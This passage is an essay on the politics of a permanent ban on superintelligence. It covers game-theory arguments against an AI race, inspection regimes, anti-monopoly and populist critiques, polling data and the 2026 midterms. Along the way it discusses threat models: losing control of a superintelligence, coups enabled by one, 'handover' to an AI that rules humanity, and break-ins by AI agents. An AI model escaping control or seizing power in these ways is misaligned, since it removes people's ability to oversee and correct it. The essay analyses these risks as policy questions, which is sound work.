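Part of Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman's case for restraint would still apply if alignment were solved. In *The Manhattan Trap*, they grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, which is the usual argument for racing, but argue that the same belief makes racing a terrible idea. A rival that shared the belief might attack before the project was finished. If the rival could steal the technology instead, the leader would gain nothing by racing. Such an advantage would also require very fast progress, which would make the AI harder to control. Whoever ran the project would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, which would make a coup much easier.

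Katzke and Futerman therefore think of the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least about an 11% chance that its rival will too. But this threshold depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 9.5 instead of 2, the threshold would be about 67%.

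They also show how fear of a rival can lead a sensible government to build something dangerous. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds one, but a 20% chance of an equally bad result if it holds back, because China might build one. It would then choose to build. Inspections that cut the 20% to 5% would change its decision, even if it didn't care about the rest of humanity.

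Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI. Friederich expected the two to look similar, and the evidence from 2026 so far supports him. The companies closest to superintelligence use the same data centres to pursue it and to train their commercial models, and they use the coding agents they sell to help build their next models.

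The danger of a coup would remain after alignment was solved, so it matters most to the case for a permanent ban. It gives a legislature good reason to oppose a national superintelligence project, because a coup might remove the legislature first. It may have less effect on a president, who might stage the coup herself and could see the project as an opportunity. Both papers treat a state as a single player, though Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that politicians have their own goals, such as winning the next election.

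### Comparing the inspectors with a holder

Inspectors who abused their power could close laboratories, harass researchers and favour some companies over others. But MIRI's inspectorate would have a list of computer chips and no soldiers, and it couldn't run an automated police force or defeat an army. It would also depend on thousands of people who could refuse, resign or talk to a newspaper, so the ordinary checks that a superintelligence might remove would still apply.

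The governments enforcing a ban would have soldiers, and the ban would give them new reasons to search buildings and bomb data centres. Adding more countries to the Council, requiring warrants for searches and publishing inspection results would make these powers harder to abuse. MIRI prefers a small Council because fewer governments would have to agree in an emergency. That may be sensible for a moratorium, but a permanent institution should probably accept slower decisions so that more people can block them.

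For the first few decades, a well-designed ban would very probably leave power less concentrated than a superintelligence with a single holder. Its advantage over a system with five keys is much less clear, because that system would also divide power while giving people the benefits of superintelligence. Both arrangements would have to keep working year after year, but enforcing the ban would get harder as the computing power needed for superintelligence fell. If a laptop were eventually enough, inspectors would have to be able to look inside every laptop in the world. A government with that ability could also find journalists' sources and opponents' plans.

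## Anti-monopoly and populist opposition to superintelligence

Technology can give some people power over others. An extreme example would be a tool that let a government look inside every laptop. Writers worried about such power long before anyone tried to build a superintelligence, and politicians now raise the same concern about AI companies. But many of these critics object to something slightly different from unchecked power, such as great wealth or a particular group of billionaires, and would be satisfied with less than a permanent ban.

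### Lewis and Herbert

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis argued that what we call humanity's power over nature is "a power exercised by some men over other men with Nature as its instrument". His examples were the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive. A passenger can fly only if the people who own the plane agree to take him.

Lewis said he wasn't complaining about abuses, which better morals might cure. He thought public ownership would only change who held the power. One nation would still have power over others, majorities over minorities, and in practice a government over its people. This is very close to the claim in premise 5 that no form of governance would remove the problem.

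However, the argument applies to every technology, and Lewis did not want to ban aeroplanes. Anyone who uses it against superintelligence specifically has to explain why superintelligence is worse. Premises 2 and 3 are meant to explain this, since an airline can turn away a passenger but can't defeat an army or ignore a court.

In Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965), an old woman tells the young hero that people once handed their thinking over to machines, hoping to become free, but this only allowed "other men with machines to enslave them". People then rebelled and destroyed the machines, and their religion has forbidden thinking machines for about ten thousand years. This may be the best-known permanent ban on AI in fiction, and the reason the woman gives for it is that machines gave some people power over others.

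The people in *Dune* have gotten rid of thinking machines, but they still aren't free. An emperor and a few noble families rule them, and a single guild controls travel between the stars. A novel isn't evidence about politics, but Herbert at least did not assume that getting rid of the machines would end concentrated power.

### Too few owners

In June 2026 the heads of several AI companies had lunch with the leaders of the G7. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sat on either side of President Trump. Senator Chris Murphy called it a "nightmare scene". *The Oligarchy Problem in American Foreign Policy* (Sitaraman, 2026) begins with this lunch and argues that concentrated wealth and power can corrupt a democracy's foreign relations as well as its domestic politics.

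In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) explores a more extreme possibility, in which human-level AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He presents this as a tail risk, unlikely but very bad, and allows that AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

The anti-monopoly objection is that a few firms own the technology, and the traditional answer is to break them up. The break-up of Standard Oil shows how this approach differs from the philosophical argument. In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld the division of the company into 34 firms. Their shares rose, and the founder, John D. Rockefeller, became richer than ever. The break-up did much to address objections to one company's control of the oil business, but not objections to Rockefeller's wealth.

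The power argument is about who commands a superintelligence. A general on an ordinary salary who commanded one wouldn't be an oligarch, but could have more power than any billionaire. A tax that gave everyone an equal share of an AI company's profits wouldn't change whose orders the AI followed. Wealth and command overlap, since a rich company can pay for lobbyists and election campaigns, but reducing one won't automatically reduce the other.

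Public ownership would satisfy many critics of monopoly, because no private firm would profit from the technology. But Lewis's objection also applies to public ownership, because it could put a head of government in command of a superintelligence, which is where Torges sees most of the risk.

An opponent of monopoly could still support a permanent ban if antitrust enforcement were certain to come too late. The order to break up Standard Oil worked because the company had to obey it, but a company whose superintelligence could defeat the police could ignore such an order. This is a strong reason to limit the companies while the courts can still stop them. It is a reason for a permanent ban only if breaking up the companies early would fail too, for example because one of the new companies would soon overtake the rest. Publishing the models might help in that case, although people with more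 computing power would still benefit more from them.

### The people against the billionaires

Populists set ordinary people against an elite, and what members of the elite say sometimes helps them. Tao Lin, a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team, said in an interview that nearly everyone would become permanently unemployable. He agreed that people "should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI", but he wasn't worried about facing them because "We live in a bubble" and "I won't meet those people." Ruxandra Teslo's *Building an unpopular world* (2026) suggests that this attitude may come from working among a small group of similar people more than from indifference, though the difference may not matter much to a voter who has just lost her job.

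Politicians on both the left and the right make the populist case. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists "AI Populists" and "MAGA Populists" among six groups competing over American AI policy. These two groups share an opponent but make quite different demands.

Bernie Sanders at first mainly proposed redistribution. His October 2025 report on AI and jobs called for a 32-hour working week, a tax on robots, and shares and board seats for workers. Most of these measures would spread money, but the board seats would also give workers some power, since they could vote against the chief executive. He added the permanent ban only in 2026, mainly because he feared that humans would lose control of AI.

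Steve Bannon accuses Silicon Valley of "techno-feudalism", but the Statement on Superintelligence, which he signed, calls for a conditional prohibition. He also doesn't always object to concentrated power. When Elon Musk fell out with Trump in June 2025, Bannon urged the president to seize Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, which would have transferred power from a billionaire to a president who already commanded the military.

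Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, told a conservative conference in September 2025 that Americans could not reconcile their traditions with the "transhumanist" ambitions of the AI industry. That month he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make developers submit their most advanced systems for government testing. The bill would also require the Energy Department to suggest ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, possibly including nationalization. Because those suggestions could include government ownership, Hawley presumably does not want to bar everyone from ever holding a superintelligence.

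The populist objection is the easiest to address without a ban, and perhaps the most dangerous to address in the wrong way. If the objection is that the wrong people are in charge, a popular president can offer to take charge herself. She might win an election on that promise and sincerely mean to serve the voters. But according to the power argument, she would then control the superintelligence, and the voters could not remove her if they changed their minds.

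Populists can reply that ordinary people have to defeat the companies first and can argue about the president's power afterwards. That makes sense when a company is merely too rich. It's much riskier with a superintelligence, because a president who controlled it might prevent that later argument.

### Losing a say

A third group worries less about who owns AI than about whether people will still decide anything. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 11 November 2026) describes an engineer at a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He told Teslo that this wasn't his preferred outcome, but that it was much better than everyone dying. After only three weeks in San Francisco, she had already found that such views were not unusual.

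People call this outcome "handover". Teslo quotes Scott Alexander, who would let an AI choose humanity's direction once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in that world, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026) summarizes two further objections: people who gave up oversight could not know whether the AI would stay aligned, and a permanent transfer would stop later generations from making their own choices.

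Her main target is an autonomous superintelligence, whereas the power argument is about an obedient one. Putting the AI under the command of an elected parliament that voters could replace would answer much of what she says about handover. But in her second essay she worries that people will lose the leverage they have through their work and their place in institutions. An obedient superintelligence could also take away that leverage, whoever commanded it.

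The usual remedies do little about this. Ten competing AI companies could automate the civil service as thoroughly as one, and a generous state income wouldn't restore people's leverage. The democratic argument is therefore the closest of the three to the philosophical one, and the best political basis for a ban that stays in place even after alignment is solved.

Even so, Teslo doesn't ask for a permanent ban. She is unsure what the solution is, but says that if the unpopular future is a direct result of developing AI at the current speed, there is a case for pausing until people have a clearer idea of how to proceed. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) goes a little further in *Being Against Handoverism*. He says not building superintelligence is the only alternative to handover he knows of that isn't at least as doomed, but adds that it would be really good if somebody came up with a better plan.

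Consent could also justify building a superintelligence. If a large majority voted to build one in a fair referendum, a democrat would need some further reason to forbid it, such as protecting the minority or people who aren't born yet.

### What the polls asked

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of people said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. But people can think AI is moving too fast without opposing it. In a March poll by Blue Rose Research (2026), 57% thought AI was advancing too fast, yet 44% were optimistic about its future and 41% were pessimistic.

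Very few pollsters have offered "never" as a separate answer. Bryson Gillette did in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the survey that produced the 64% figure the Future of Life Institute publicized with its Statement. Common Dreams reports a Data for Progress poll on the Sanders and Casar bill, and *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a newer Bryson Gillette poll. The table compares these polls with two about stopping AI development and with the November survey that Teslo describes.

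| Poll | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025, 2,000 adults | How anyone should develop superhuman AI, if at all | 30% never; 34% only once confirmed controllable and safe |
| CBS News/YouGov, September 2026, 2,051 adults | What US companies should do about "the speed of A.I. research and development" | 12% stop; 43% slow down; 37% keep the current pace; 7% speed up |
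| Quinnipiac, September 2026, 1,202 adults | Whether US companies should stop or slow "powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" | 30% stop; 47% slow down; 14% keep the current pace; 5% move faster |
| Data for Progress, autumn 2026, over 1,300 likely voters | A bill to pause advanced AI temporarily and prohibit superintelligence permanently | 68% support; 25% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026, 1,000 registered voters | Companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything" | 58% oppose |
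| Blue Rose Research, November 2026, about 2,000 adults | Whether superintelligent AI agents should exist | 45% want none at all |

The wording of the question makes a large difference. CBS and Quinnipiac polled within ten days of each other, but 12% chose "stop" in the CBS poll and 30% did in the Quinnipiac poll. Quinnipiac mentioned powerful systems and safety, which probably made stopping sound more reasonable. Its stop was also temporary, and some people may have chosen it for that reason.

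The 68% for the bill is harder to interpret, because people had to accept or reject the pause and the permanent ban together. Someone who liked the pause but had doubts about the ban could easily have said yes. The 58% who opposed companies building superintelligence might include people who would trust a government or an international body with it.

Only the 2025 survey asked about both a permanent prohibition and concentrated power. It found that 65% of adults thought "concentration of power in whoever creates technology" was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, but only 30% chose "never". So at least 35% of adults, more than half of those who accepted the reason, didn't want a permanent prohibition.

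The published totals also don't show how many people both accepted the reason and chose "never", which could be anywhere from none to 30%. People rated each reason separately, and nearly equal shares accepted extinction (66%), uncontrollable AI (66%) and AI replacing human decisions (65%) as reasons. Majorities also thought there were good reasons to build superhuman AI, such as ending disease, ageing and death (58%). Many were probably agreeing that each consideration mattered, without deciding what it should lead to.

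Many Americans worry that AI will concentrate power. In a March 2025 YouGov poll cited in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 74% were concerned that AI would concentrate power in technology companies, while 37% were concerned that it could end the human race. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reports that Americans are much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. Campaigners who talk mainly about extinction may be neglecting a more common fear.

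But people can share this fear without wanting a ban. In a June poll reported in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), likely voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered. None of these pollsters asked whether people would still want a ban on a superintelligence that reliably obeyed its owner. Blue Rose came closest by asking about futures that the companies regard as successes. In that poll, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, which is different from a world in which one person runs the AI.

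### The midterms

The populists had much to celebrate in the Democrats' landslide of November 2026. According to Gage, an NBC exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Two AI populist groups had targeted eleven candidates, all of whom lost. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) counts "tech oligarchs" among the biggest losers.

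Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI played a role in the election but didn't seem to decide people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech*, however, attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to their use of voters' anxiety about AI and technology.

Hashim could be right even if the exit poll is accurate, because a lifelong Democrat who calls AI a major factor would probably have voted for the Democrat anyway. The eleven defeats are also weak evidence, because in a landslide it is hard to know who would have lost without the advertisements. AI also started low, ranking 29th out of 39 issues in a survey that Gizmodo reported, though it had risen faster than any other issue over the past year.

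The results of local ballot measures are much clearer, with voters going against the industry in 40 out of 41 votes on data centres. But these votes may be about electricity bills, noise or water, and blocking data centres could further concentrate the power that populists want to disperse. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data-centre capacity. Capacity would then be scarcer, which would favour companies that already have data centres and make it harder for newcomers to compete with them.

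Election spending also doesn't fit a simple contest between the people and billionaires, since the safety and populist groups outspent the industry's side. By Gage's figures, political groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the elections, with $44.4 million from the safety and populist groups and $27.9 million from the industry's side. The industry's side received large donations from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president and his wife.

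### Whether the warning helps the companies

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, James O'Sullivan argues that talk of superintelligence is itself a way of gaining power. Executives who warn of catastrophe become humanity's "reluctant guardians", which helps them attract enormous investment and avoid ordinary regulation. They then say they can't slow down, because someone less careful would get there first. Meanwhile, he says, politicians neglect people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose handheld devices time their movements.

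O'Sullivan uses OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 as an example. The board dismissed Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and within days Altman had returned and most of the board had left. O'Sullivan concludes that profit mattered more than saving humanity. The episode also bears on premise 3, because the employees had the power to refuse and used it to get Altman reinstated.

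His criticism is a serious problem for anyone who makes the power argument in public. Supporters of a ban say that the first holder of a superintelligence could dominate everybody else, but so do people who want to win the race. When Trump rejected a slowdown in September, he said that "whoever wins AI, wins". A politician who believes premise 2 may decide that nobody should have a superintelligence, or may decide to get one quickly.

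The charge that talk of superintelligence distracts people from present problems is less convincing after this year's break-ins by AI agents, which are hard to dismiss as speculation. Dario Amodei responded to them by calling for a more moderate pace, although a cynic could say that a slowdown would suit a leading company like his. Voters who had heard a great deal about superintelligence also still restricted data centres and complained about jobs.

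O'Sullivan would give workers a say over the software that manages them, put some computing power under public or cooperative ownership, and give citizens' assemblies real authority over contentious uses of AI. He says these reforms make sense whether or not superintelligence arrives. They do, and they would also give people useful practice at controlling powerful systems. But an assembly's decisions matter only if they are enforced, and a superintelligence could make enforcement difficult. He also wants the public to decide whether to pursue human-level AI at all, which means they could choose to pursue it.

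### A gift to China

Other critics think opponents of superintelligence would help America's rivals. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) argues that a Western ban would give China a monopoly and drive research towards rogue states and criminals, so that "only outlaws" would develop superintelligence. The essay also notes that more than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, but no pause followed.

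This objection, like Friederich's worry about developers abroad, is a good one against a ban in one country, such as Sanders's, but much weaker against a treaty that binds both the United States and China. The two governments have shown small signs that they can cooperate on this. EconoTimes reported in November that they were developing a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents involving superintelligence.

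The objection also depends on premise 2, because a ban would give a rival little if coming second were only a commercial setback. If coming second meant submission, Americans would have good reason to fear a Chinese victory, and everyone else would have equally good reason to fear an American one. The essay proposes a "good" superintelligence that would neutralize rogue AIs and enforce global standards, but it doesn't explain who could stop that superintelligence, or the people giving it orders, if they turned out not to be good.
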